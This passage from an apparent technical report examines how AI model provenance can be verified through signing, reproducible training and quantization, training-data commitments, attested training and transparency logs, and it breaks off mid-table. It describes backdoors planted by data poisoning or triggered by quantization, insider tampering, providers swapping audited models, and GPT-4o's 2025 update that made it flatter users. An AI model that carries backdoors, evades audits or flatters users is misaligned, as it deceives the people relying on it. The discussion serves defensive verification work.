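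Signatures remained uncommon in 2026. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reported that Hugging Face hosted over two million models, and that many repositories offered little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from. Cisco's toolkit works without signatures by comparing the weights of two models to estimate whether one derives from the other, which is useful when a publisher hides a model's ancestry. It cannot replace a hash, because a slightly altered copy would also look related to the original.

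Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reported that NVIDIA was expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, which would give it a much larger model hub. If NVIDIA required signatures there, most open-weight models would have them. For now, users who refuse unsigned models give up most of what is available. NVIDIA and Microsoft allow for this in their joint guidance. According to Help Net Security, they ask companies to record an unsigned model as an open risk but do not tell them to reject it.

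### Is it too early or too expensive?

According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, the most reasonable alternative to their view is that tampering is not the most urgent problem with open models, that the tools and the wider ecosystem are still too unstable for a solution, and that any workable solution would cost too much.

Their measurements answer the complaint about overhead fairly well, and Kliukovkin's test strengthens that answer for users who hash while downloading. They reply to the complaint about instability that hubs can add signing first, without changing the software that trains and runs models. That is reasonable for signing, and NGC shows that a hub can do it. But verifying models at load time requires changes to the software that runs them, and IBM's warning about breaking changes suggests that the sceptics were partly right.

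The objection about urgency is harder to answer. The past incidents that Meiklejohn and colleagues list include more than a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face, impostors using well-known names, and the intern who interfered with training at ByteDance. A signature alone would not have stopped any of these, since the culprits uploaded their own files or acted before signing. For the attacks that signing does stop, such as a hub replacing a model, they mostly argue that the attack would be easy. Still, a hub that switched files for a single user might never be caught without signatures, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that the risk is small. Because signing takes a publisher so little effort, waiting for a disaster like DigiNotar seems hard to justify.

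### Signed claims about a model

CoSAI wants signatures to cover more than a model's files. A publisher could also sign a statement about how it made the model, or about a property such as a test score. CoSAI's guide groups these uses into three levels so that an organisation can start with the simplest. In the examples below, a ministry adapts a laboratory's model to its own work.

| Level | What the signatures establish | Example |
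|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic integrity | Who released the files, and that nobody has changed them since | The laboratory signs the manifest |
| 2. Lineage | Which earlier models and other components the signer says it used | The ministry trains the model further, signs the result and names the hash of the laboratory's version |
| 3. Structured claims and policy | What the signer claims about training, tests and legal compliance, in a form that software can read | The laboratory signs its test scores, and the ministry's software rejects any model without them |

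A signed claim, like any provenance statement, can be false. CoSAI therefore leaves it to users to decide whose claims to believe, and expects them to trust a publisher less after it has signed something untrue. They can do that only if someone discovers that the claim was false.

Signed claims would have helped in the Llama 4 Maverick affair, in which the model that earned Meta's leaderboard score was not the one it released. If Meta had signed the score together with the hash of the model that earned it, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have seen that their copy had a different hash. Meta could still have signed the score with the wrong hash, but that would have been a specific false statement rather than an ambiguous announcement.

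Most of this was still planned in 2025. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced OMS, they said the section for extra information was awaiting support, and CoSAI expected later releases of the tool to add signed records of a model's origin. Organisations will also adopt the levels at different speeds, so a ministry that demands structured claims will receive models with only a basic signature and will have to reject them or accept less evidence.

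Evidence of lineage is particularly weak for quantized copies. A company can sign its quantized copy and name the original's hash, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest company can sign a backdoored copy just as easily. Someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the results to check whether the copy came from the signed original.

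## Can weights be rebuilt? Training, conversion and quantization

Rebuilders check a program by repeating the build and comparing hashes. They can check weights the same way, by repeating the training or the conversion to a quantized copy, but only if the computers' arithmetic gives exactly the same result each time. On the machines that train models, the results often vary between runs.

### Why the order of addition matters

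Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4.

| Order | First step | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 | 100.4, which rounds to 100 | 100.4, which rounds to 100 |
| 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) | 0.8 | 100.8, which rounds to 101 |

The computer followed its rounding rule correctly both times. The 32-bit format that many chips use for running totals keeps about seven digits instead of three, so the errors are smaller but arise in the same way. In that format, 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 gives 16,777,216 if the computer adds the ones separately, and 16,777,218 if it adds them together first.

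Training a language model consists largely of computing long sums. Graphics processors (GPUs) do this quickly by splitting each sum among many small processors and combining the partial sums, so the order of addition depends on the split. If one processor adds the three numbers above from left to right, it gets 100. If one processor holds the 100 while another adds the two 0.4s, the combined result is 101.

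*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the order of addition varies. Developers divide a model, a batch of training text or one long document among several GPUs, and each choice changes where the sums are split. The software that combines the partial sums chooses its method based on the number of GPUs and the network between them. Some programs add each partial sum as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on which processor finishes first and can change between two runs on the same machine. Even with the order fixed, chips from different makers can round intermediate results differently.

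These differences grow during training, because a change in the last digit of one weight slightly alters every later step. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in such tiny effects produce meaningfully different models. The problem is worse in the low-precision formats that make training cheaper. When Rhyner and colleagues split a model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed in a 4-bit format as in a common 16-bit one.

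### Training the same model twice

Training also involves deliberate randomness, such as the starting weights and the order of the documents. Developers can easily control this randomness by recording and reusing the number (the seed) that starts each random sequence. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, cites work by Chen and colleagues, who recorded the random choices, replayed them, and patched the GPU routines whose results varied. They exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model.

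Large laboratories have their own reasons to want repeatable training, because engineers have trouble finding a bug when they can't repeat the faulty step. *DASH* (2026) reports that industry increasingly treats repeatable training as standard practice, although fixing the order of the sums can cut the work a GPU does per second by up to 37.9%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic.

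A laboratory can repeat its own run on the same machines. Outside rebuilders probably have fewer GPUs, or GPUs from another maker, so repeatability on the same hardware is not enough for them.

| What the rebuilder has | What must hold | How to achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| The same machines in the same arrangement | Two runs agree | Fix the order of the sums |
| A different number of GPUs | The split does not affect the result | Use one order for every split, or add without rounding |
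| GPUs from another maker | The chip does not affect the result | Add without rounding, or share a record of how each value rounded |

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer compute with more digits than needed and then round, so that different GPUs usually arrive at the same value. GPUs can still disagree when a result is close to a rounding boundary. When rounding to three digits, for example, one GPU might get 100.4999 and round it to 100, while another gets 100.5001 and rounds it to 101. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in the close cases and shares the record with the auditor, who rounds the same way. The method gave exact copies across three types of NVIDIA GPU, but the larger of the two models had only 117 million weights, and Llama 4 Maverick has over 3,000 times as many.

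Rhyner and colleagues instead avoid rounding during the sums. Their 4-bit format stores each number as one of a few values, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 6, times a power of two shared by a block of 32 numbers. The products in a sum are therefore whole multiples of one small unit. If their absolute values add up to less than 2^24 of these units, every partial sum fits exactly into the 32-bit format, so the order of addition does not affect the result. Their program, CertiSum, checks this condition in advance with little computation and switches to a slower exact method when the check fails or would seldom succeed.

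They trained an 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps on AMD and on NVIDIA chips and got bit-for-bit identical results. On AMD chips, getting identical results made each training step 11.8% to 60.5% slower with larger inputs and up to 77.3% slower with smaller ones. An earlier system, OPEN-1B, also reproduced training across different hardware but, by their account, took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary training. The experiment shows that the arithmetic can match, but 200 steps is a small part of a full run, and other problems might appear over months of training.

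The laboratory also has to train more slowly to make its arithmetic reproducible, because nobody can exactly repeat a run whose own arithmetic varied. A 90-day training run would take 11 to 54 days longer with CertiSum's slowdown for larger inputs, and 15 to 20 months in total with OPEN-1B's slowdown. A rebuilder then has to repeat the whole run. With a hundredth of the laboratory's GPUs, even the 90-day run without any slowdown would take almost 25 years.

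Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that very few organisations could retrain a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to check it. They also consider current frontier training non-deterministic, but this objection has weakened as laboratories adopt repeatable training. Cost is the more lasting obstacle, because repeating a frontier run costs about as much as the original. Recompiling a program is cheap enough for volunteers to do it for all of Debian.

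### Training transcripts and proof-of-learning

Rebuilders could avoid most of this cost by repeating only part of the training run. In a scheme called proof-of-learning, the trainer regularly saves the weights as checkpoints, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for each, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a related proposal from Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in which the trainer provides a training transcript meant to convince a verifier that a particular procedure and dataset produced the model.

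Ordinary training varies slightly between runs, so the verifier has to accept results that are close but not identical. A cheater can exploit this tolerance by inventing a series of checkpoints close enough together to pass, without doing the training. Zingg and colleagues judge proof-of-learning too fragile to rely on. Exactly reproducible training would remove the tolerance, since the verifier could compare the hashes of two checkpoints and reject any difference.

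Even then, a verifier who checks only some intervals can miss one that was tampered with. Suppose a developer divides a run into 100 intervals and adds poisoned data in one of them. A verifier who repeats ten intervals at random has a 10% chance of including the poisoned one. A hundred rebuilders could cover the whole run by taking one interval each, but they would all need the training data, and a rebuilder who falsely confirmed the poisoned interval would defeat the check.

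Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that both training transcripts and related work on forged checkpoints require the verifier to see information such as the entire training dataset. This rules the method out for most commercial models, because laboratories usually keep that information secret, partly for competitive reasons and partly because it can contain personal or copyrighted material.

### Committing to the training data

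A laboratory that won't publish its dataset can still commit to it by publishing a value that fixes its contents without revealing them. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a commitment that lets the laboratory later prove whether a particular document was in the dataset.

An ordinary Merkle tree, the structure behind transparency logs, is not enough because the laboratory would have to show the whole list to prove that a document is absent. An inclusion proof, which shows that a document is in the tree, also contains the hashes of neighbouring entries, so anyone who guessed a neighbouring document could confirm the guess by hashing it.

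Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore turn to a zero-knowledge set, a commitment whose proofs reveal as little as possible about the other members. Such a set commonly relies on a verifiable random function, a formula with a secret key that assigns each document one random-looking value. Only the key's owner can compute the value, but anybody can check a proof that it is right. In a common version of the design, a newspaper could find out whether a laboratory had used one of its articles as follows:

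1. Before releasing the model, the laboratory uses its secret key to assign every training document a position in a very large, mostly empty tree. It puts the document's hash there and publishes the root.
2. The newspaper sends the laboratory the article.
3. The laboratory returns the article's position, a proof that the position is correct, and the hashes that link the position to the published root.
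4. If the position holds the article's hash, the article was in the committed set. If the position is empty, it was not.

The laboratory cannot name a different, empty position, because the function allows only one valid position for each document. It also cannot change the tree's contents afterwards without changing the root.

The newspaper wants to know what the training software read, but the commitment covers only the list of documents. A dishonest laboratory could leave the article off the list and train on it anyway. An honest laboratory could also give a misleading answer if its copy of the article has an extra space or a different headline, because the altered copy gets a different position. If each entry represents a whole collection of documents, the laboratory can prove only that a collection is present or absent.

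The commitment is still useful because, if a leaked file or a former employee later shows that the laboratory trained on the article, the false proof becomes evidence of deception. A commitment to page contents would also expose changes in datasets that developers publish as lists of web addresses. Zingg and colleagues note that the linked pages can change or disappear, and an attacker can use such a change to poison the data.

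### Atlas and attested training

A record made during training can link the committed data to the weights. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a prototype that produces such records automatically. The training code runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine provided by its processor. The processors are made by Intel, where the three researchers work.

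Suppose a ministry pays a cloud company to train a laboratory's open-weight model further on the ministry's own case files. Atlas would record the work in four steps:

1. A program on the cloud company's machine hashes the laboratory's model, the case files and the training code, and checks them against the expected values.
2. The training runs inside the trusted execution environment, while the program records the settings and the changes to the model.
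3. The program hashes the new model and signs a record of everything that went in and came out, using a key from the protected environment. The record also contains the hashes of the signed records for the inputs, so a reader can follow the chain back to the original model.
4. It submits the record to a transparency log, which in the prototype is a modified version of Sigstore's Rekor.

If someone at the cloud company replaced the case files before the first step, the files' hash would not match the expected value. If someone swapped the finished model, its hash would not match the signed record.

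Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by further training two existing models, both small by the standards of current language models, and measured an overhead of less than 8%. The main limit is that their protected environment covers the CPU, while large models train on GPUs. Atlas can secure the data's path between the CPU and the GPU, but Spoczynski and colleagues are waiting for GPUs that can protect and attest their own computation.

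Zingg and colleagues add that attested training has worked only for small models and for further training of existing ones, and that users would have to trust the hardware maker instead of the developer. That may suit the ministry, because Intel has no obvious interest in its case files. It is less reassuring if the ministry suspects a government that could compel the hardware maker as well as the developer. Spoczynski and colleagues also assume that the log's operator and the people who check the records are honest.

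### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the trusted hardware. Such a proof lets a checker verify that a statement is true without seeing the private data behind it. A laboratory could prove that it ran a stated training procedure on the committed data and obtained weights with a given hash. The checker would not need the dataset or GPUs like the laboratory's.

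Researchers have built such proofs for simple statistical models and for some neural networks. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, the proofs are either very large or take a lot of computing to produce, and nobody has shown that any of these systems can handle a large model.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that this results from the approach researchers have taken so far and is not a fundamental limit. Many earlier proofs convert the calculation into a simpler kind of arithmetic. The paper proposes instead that the proof check the floating-point calculation the GPU actually did, including the rounding. The order of the sums then matters much less, because the proof concerns one particular run and nobody has to reproduce it.

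The laboratory would first commit to a training specification, which could stay private. During the run it would commit to intermediate results in Merkle trees, and observers would record the traffic between its machines. It would then produce one proof about the model's starting state, further proofs about steps during the run, and statements that the training followed agreed rules throughout. Peigné and colleagues intend the scheme for international agreements that limit how much computing a developer may use. Today, such agreements would depend on developers' own reports.

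They estimate that a working prototype would take about 36 months and add less than 10% to the cost of training, compared with six to ten years to develop special chips for the same purpose. The prototype figures are forecasts by people who want others to pursue the idea, and they list 13 open research and engineering problems. The design covers only dense pre-training, the long first stage of training for a model that uses all its weights on every token. It would not cover Maverick, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. It also would not cover the further training that developers give nearly all models after pre-training, when an insider might most easily add a backdoor.

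### What fully open models change

Some developers publish the weights, training data and code together. Zingg and colleagues cite the OLMo models from the American non-profit institute Ai2 and Apertus from Switzerland as examples. Outsiders can learn much more from such a release than from weights alone. They can search the data for questions from a public test that the model supposedly never saw, read the training code, and retrain from a published checkpoint to see whether the result roughly matches the claims.

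But they can't confirm that the published data and code produced the published weights. Hatta makes the same point about the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which ranks releases by how much they disclose. Even with a release in the top class, which has all 17 components public, someone who follows the recipe isn't guaranteed to get identical weights. A developer could publish clean data, train on something else, and probably not be caught. Zingg and colleagues doubt that openness deters dishonest AI developers the way it deters dishonest software developers, who know that anyone can rebuild the program and compare.

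Even rebuilding identical weights would not rule out a backdoor. The training data of a frontier model is too large for anyone to inspect thoroughly, and a few poisoned documents can be enough to plant one. If investigators find these documents, the developer can plausibly blame whoever wrote the web pages. Some of the data may also come from another company's closed model, whose training outsiders cannot examine.

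Openness still makes several of the other methods possible. A developer that has published its data has no need to withhold a training transcript for secrecy. If it also trained deterministically and saved its checkpoints, volunteers could repeat intervals of the run. Zingg and colleagues accept that verifiable training has worked for models of about a billion weights. At that size, a fully open release with deterministic training could come close to a reproducible build, though each rebuilder would need far more computing power than a Debian volunteer does.

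### How a GGUF file is made

Most people who run open models on their own computers use quantized copies, and quantizing a model takes far less computing than training it. Many of these copies are in GGUF, a file format that llama.cpp and several other programs use. Liu and Tsai tested how many popular GGUF files an outsider could rebuild bit for bit from the original weights.

The quantizing software divides the weights into blocks. In a common 4-bit format, it stores a small whole number, or code, for each weight and a few shared scales for each block, so that a weight is roughly its scale multiplied by its code. It tries several scales for a block and keeps the one that gives the smallest error. If two scales are almost equally good, a difference in the last digit of the calculation can change which one the software keeps, and a different scale can give the weights different codes.

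Publishers often quantize with an importance matrix, a table that records which weights matter most when the model processes sample text. The software then gives priority to preserving those weights. A rebuilder therefore needs the original weights, the exact recipe, any importance matrix, and details of the software and machine used.

### The audit of 198 repositories

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None of the 198 that contained model weights included enough information to rebuild a representative file.

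The result sounds worse than it is, because all 198 files were bound to fail one part of the test. That part required a record of the build environment, meaning the compiler, the type of processor and the settings for arithmetic, and the GGUF format has no field for this information. Liu and Tsai also searched the repositories' descriptions and found that 19 named the version of llama.cpp but none gave the full environment. The original weights and any importance matrix were obtainable for 148 of the 198, though this counts the parent model's weights when the publisher had trained that model further.

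To test whether the missing details matter, they tried to rebuild eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories. All four came from one publisher, which supplied its full-precision weights and importance matrices and named its llama.cpp version. When they followed only the published descriptions, one of the eight rebuilt files was identical to the original. Two settings that the descriptions left out explained most of the failures.

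The first was the choice of precision for each table of weights. A file labelled "Q4_K_M" should be mostly 4-bit, but the publisher had kept some tables at higher precision. The file records which ones, so a rebuilder can copy those choices. The second was floating-point contraction, a setting that lets the compiler merge a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. At three-digit precision, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 if the computer rounds the product 1.0201 to 1.02 before subtracting, and 0.0001 if it does not.

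| Files | Identical from the description alone | With both settings, on x86 | With both settings, on Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, three newer models | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 8-bit, three newer models | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4-bit, one older model | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 8-bit, one older model | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

x86 is the processor family in most PCs, and Arm is the one in phones and recent Apple computers. The two extra failures on Arm are harmless because the codes that differ are in blocks of zeros, where every code is multiplied by a scale of zero and the result is still zero. A hash comparison would still reject these files. The older model's 4-bit file failed everywhere because its version of llama.cpp compiled differently depending on the machine, and none of the six configurations that Liu and Tsai tried matched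 the publisher's.

They also tried to recompute an importance matrix from the sample text that the publisher had linked. None of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tables. Publishers therefore have to release the matrix itself. Liu and Tsai did, however, exactly reproduce the conversion from the developer's format to a full-precision GGUF file for the one repository they tested.

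All four repositories belonged to a publisher that discloses more than most, so seven out of eight is probably close to the best case. A rebuilder willing to guess the environment could match at least three of the audited files, but nobody has measured how many of the rest could be matched this way.

### One compiler setting

Rebuilders have to guess the environment because it can affect the result. Liu and Tsai quantized one model of 1.5 billion weights on an Arm Mac and an x86 Linux computer. The two machines produced different results in three of the four formats tested. Each machine gave the same result ten times in a row, so randomness did not cause the difference. The results matched in the fourth format, which does not search for the best scale.

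When they compiled llama.cpp with floating-point contraction switched off, all four formats matched on both machines. They then measured the effect on quality using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts ordinary text, where lower is better. Perplexity was 10.744 with the default setting and 10.750 with contraction off. The 0.06% increase is too small to distinguish from chance, though they measured it for only one model and one format.

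An independent developer had already found the cause and proposed in July 2026 that llama.cpp switch contraction off by default, but the project had not adopted the change by September. The change looks worthwhile, since it would let rebuilders on the tested machines get the same hash with almost no loss in quality. They would still need to know which version of llama.cpp was used, and other compilers or processors might introduce new differences.

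### Having rebuilders check quantized models

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of the inputs as well as the finished file. The manifest would list the hash of the source weights, the recipe, the hash of the importance matrix, the build environment, and small files such as the chat template. Rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log, which users would read instead of repeating the conversion themselves.

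The proposal copies the arrangement for Debian packages and seems practical. Liu and Tsai did all their rebuilds on two ordinary computers, and an existing tool, ggufpacker, already reproduces conversions exactly on different machines. The proposal does not automatically extend to formats whose quantizing software runs on GPUs, where the order of sums may vary again. Liu and Tsai suggest hardware-attested builds for those formats.

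A rebuilder might hope to save time by checking only a random sample of the file. The publisher would put a Merkle root over all the blocks in the manifest, and the rebuilder would recompute some blocks and check them against the root. If the file has N blocks, an attacker has altered m of them, and the rebuilder checks k, then the chance of finding at least one altered block is at least

1 − e^(−km/N)

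For a 99% chance of finding at least one altered block, the rebuilder needs to check k = (N/m) × ln(100) ≈ 4.6 N/m blocks, where N is the total number of blocks and m is the number altered. Liu and Tsai tested a model of 1.5 billion weights, about 1.1 billion of which are stored in 4-bit blocks of 256 weights, or about 4.3 million blocks. If an attacker alters 100 blocks, N/m is 43,000 and the rebuilder has to check about 198,000 blocks, or 4.6% of the total.

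If the attacker alters fewer blocks, the rebuilder must check more than 4.6% of the file. To have a 99% chance of finding a single altered block, the rebuilder must check 99% of the file. Each check also needs its own inclusion proof, and the rebuilder has to confirm that the source weights are genuine, which usually means downloading and hashing all of them. At that point, rebuilding the whole file is simpler and more certain.

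Exact rebuilding matters because targeted edits can evade statistical comparisons. When honest rebuilds differ slightly, a rebuilder who accepts any file whose differences look statistically normal could miss such edits.

### When the source model is malicious

An exact match proves that the quantized file came from the source weights, but not that those weights are safe. Similarly, rebuilding xz would have reproduced the backdoor in its official release.

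Quantized models have a version of this problem that ordinary programs do not. Rounding changes how a model behaves, so researchers have prepared full-precision models that behave normally in tests but maliciously after quantization. Even if the person who quantizes such a model is honest, rebuilders who start from the same weights will get the same malicious file and report a match, and every signature will be valid. Liu and Tsai ran the public code for one such attack on a small model and did not get a working backdoor, so the attack may not be easy to carry out, but other researchers have reported success with several quantization methods.

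The importance matrix leaves a similar gap. The manifest fixes which matrix the publisher used, so nobody can swap it later, but the publisher might have chosen a harmful one. Safety testers therefore need to test the quantized file that people will run.

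## Where the analogy fails for closed models

Safety testers need a copy of the quantized file that people will run in order to test it. Customers of a closed model receive only its answers. The developer could still publish a hash of the model in a transparency log, but logs for certificates and programs depend on several conditions that a closed model does not meet.

### The customer has no file to hash

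The go command hashes the code it downloads and compares the result with the log. A customer of a closed model has nothing to hash, so the customer can't check a logged hash. According to Zingg and colleagues, these customers can only study the model from outside. They can rerun public tests, or compare the pattern of the model's answers with earlier patterns to detect a substitution.

Programmers guard against unwanted updates by pinning a version, which means setting their software to use only that version. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that pinning requires either a local copy of the version or a neutral registry that cannot rewrite its history. Customers of a closed model usually have neither. As an example, they cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers had no public changelog and no way to return to the earlier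 version. One test can't show that the model got worse overall, but customers who relied on that skill could not find out what had changed. A transparency log could provide a permanent record by listing each version with a date and a hash, but it could not make the company keep the old weights running.

The customer therefore has to rely on someone or something with access to the servers to do the hashing. This could be an independent evaluator on a visit, or the servers' own hardware, which can sign a statement about the software it has loaded.

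### The publisher is also a suspect

Software logs mostly protect honest publishers, who search them for signatures they did not make. With closed models, much of the worry is about the company itself. Zingg and colleagues consider, among other adversaries, a malicious developer that serves a different model from the one users expect. Such a developer would find nothing unexpected in the log because it wrote every entry.

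The log is still useful to a company that distrusts some of its own staff. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on verifying AI development, points out that proving which version is running protects developers against insiders. But protection against the company's leadership requires evidence from someone the leadership does not control, such as an outside evaluator who signs the entry.

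### Nobody outside can recognise a wrong entry

In the Go database, a second hash for one version is a sign that something is wrong, and rebuilders can compile a program's public source code and check that the hashes match. But outsiders reading a closed developer's entries see only random-looking strings and cannot get the files those strings were computed from.

The log could recover part of the Go test by accepting only one entry for each version name, so that a changed model needs a new name. Some companies would have to change how they name models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Each involved new post-training (further training that shapes how a language model answers), but the model's name stayed the same.

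Even with unique names, a developer could log a ministry's special version under a name that looks like an internal test. Monitors could ask about any entry that lacks an evaluator's signature, but they would have to take the developer's word that nobody outside the company was using it.

### No program refuses an unlogged version

Chrome rejects a certificate without log timestamps. A customer's program can't reject an unlogged model in the same way, because it receives only text and perhaps a version name, and the server can attach any name to any model.

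Hosts could at least provide better labels. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for judging what providers disclose after deploying a model. The questions cover whether a host reveals the underlying version and quantization format, identifies deployments by a hash of their content, and keeps past records available. With hash-based labels, a customer's program could refuse any answer whose label is missing from the log. A dishonest server could copy a label from the log, so the developer should also sign each answer together with its label. The signature would not prevent a model swap, but if someone later exposed one, customers would hold signed false statements as evidence.

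### The served system keeps changing

A Debian package stays the same until the next release, and every user of that release gets the same file. Companies change closed models more often, and customers can receive different versions at the same time for ordinary reasons. OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small number of users before launch. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company serves Claude models on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, each of which needs its own optimizations, and that it sends changes to small "canary" groups first. Cesarano and Monperrus add that routing rules and inference software can alter a system's output while the weights stay the same. So a customer who gets a worse answer than a colleague can't conclude that anyone has singled them out.

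The developer could log every permitted combination of weights, software and settings, including trial versions. A log could hold that many entries, as certificate logs already hold hundreds of millions each, but no evaluator could retest them all. Each additional permitted variant would also make a hidden one harder to spot, because a version made for one ministry would look like another trial. It would be more practical for evaluators to sign entries for new weights, which a company releases a few times a year, and for the company's deployment software to log every configuration change automatically.

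### What a reader learns from weights

Disclosing the weights would help less than disclosing source code. A programmer can find the line of source code that sends passwords to a stranger, but weights are billions of numbers with no such line. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish files whose behaviour people can infer by reading them, such as prompts and scripts, from trained files, whose behaviour they can't. Zingg and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an attacker can plant a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with full access to the weights. Practical detectors do find some poisoned models, but they often miss poisoning that has no trigger.

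A log entry can establish that the model running in June is the one that evaluators tested in March, but it can't show what the model does. Readers have to rely on tests for that, and the entry's main use is to identify which model was tested.

### Grok's prompt, GPT-4o's update and Claude's bugs

Three companies published accounts of failures in 2025, and only one of these failures came from a change to the weights.

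On 14 May, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced the company's explanation that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, circumventing its code review. xAI did not name the person or give the wording of the change. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change.

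The promise did not hold up well. In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a software update that had given the bot outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that a sentence xAI blamed was missing from its published prompt history. He attributed this to a manual publishing process and urged the company to update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

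By November the repository was fuller, covering Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). But in September 2026 xAI's GitHub page still listed the repository as last updated on 18 November 2025. Outsiders could not tell whether the prompts had stayed the same for almost ten months or the company had stopped publishing them.

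Prompts are easier to interpret than weights, but xAI still had to run experiments to find which lines had caused the July posts. Its explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), included a line that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". A reader might have found that line worrying, but would probably not have predicted the posts.

OpenAI's failure did involve the weights. On 24 and 25 April it rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. On the night of 27 April it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

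If OpenAI had logged its weights, outsiders could have seen from the new hash that the model had changed, several days before the company explained why. Testers would have had a reason to repeat their tests, but they might still have missed the fault, because OpenAI's own evaluations generally looked good and the users in its trial seemed to like the new model. Sunday's edit would not have appeared in a log of weights.

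Anthropic traced its failure to three overlapping bugs in August and September. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of the model's requests. On 25 August the company introduced a faulty setting on its Google chips, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The same day it deployed new code for choosing each next token, which exposed an old compiler fault that sometimes made the software discard the most probable token.

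| Failure | What changed | Visible in a log of weight hashes? | Visible if the log also covered the configuration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May | System prompt | No | Yes, if the deployment software wrote the entry |
| Grok, July | Code that brought in old instructions | No | Yes, if the configuration included that code |
| GPT-4o, April | Weights, then the prompt | Yes, for the weights | Yes, for both |
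| Claude, misrouted requests | Routing | Probably not | The change, but not the fault |
| Claude, wrong characters | Server settings | No | The change, but not the fault |
| Claude, lost tokens | Code for choosing tokens | No | The change, but not the fault |

The word "probably" is needed because Anthropic does not say whether the long-input servers had the same weights as the others. A fuller log would have given users dates to compare with their complaints, but a list of dated hashes would not have shown outsiders the cause right away. Even Anthropic's engineers, who knew about a routing change on 29 August, did not immediately connect it with that day's sharp rise in complaints.

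### Committing to weights that stay secret

A developer may refuse to publish even a plain hash of its weights. A hash does not reveal the file, but anyone with a candidate file can hash it and check whether the hashes match. A rival could use this to find out whether a company's supposedly original model is an open-weight model under a new name.

The risk is greater for small pieces of data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a way to prove how a laboratory trained a model, commits to the weights row by row. A row of a quantized model can take relatively few values, so an auditor who suspected a particular row could compute its commitment and confirm the guess. The remedy is to mix in a secret random number, often called a salt. A simple version for a whole model is

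c = H(salt ‖ H(weights))

where the salt is 32 random bytes. The developer publishes c and keeps the salt. To open the commitment later, it reveals the salt and the hash of the weights, and anyone can recompute c.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties a commitment scheme needs. The scheme must be hiding, so that the commitment c reveals nothing about the data, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly open the same c to two different models. The paper's example is an insurance company that passes an audit with one model and could then quietly switch to another. Binding prevents the company from later claiming that its commitment always referred to the second model.

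Hiding the weights' identity in log entries prevents outsiders from telling whether two entries refer to the same weights, so a company could sell last year's model as a new one. Outsiders also can't discover that a closed model is a renamed open one, which some customers would want to know.

*IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI services, has the provider publish a commitment to its full-precision model when it deploys the model. But a provider could commit to one model and deploy another from the first day. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which builds proofs about answers on such a commitment, assumes that the commitment to the correct weights is sound, so somebody still has to check that it is.

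### A sample log entry

Suppose a laboratory releases a closed model and lets an independent evaluator hash the weights on its servers. The log entry might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes.

| Field | Example | How the laboratory or evaluator produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Version name | lab-model-7.2 | The laboratory chooses a name that it has never used before |
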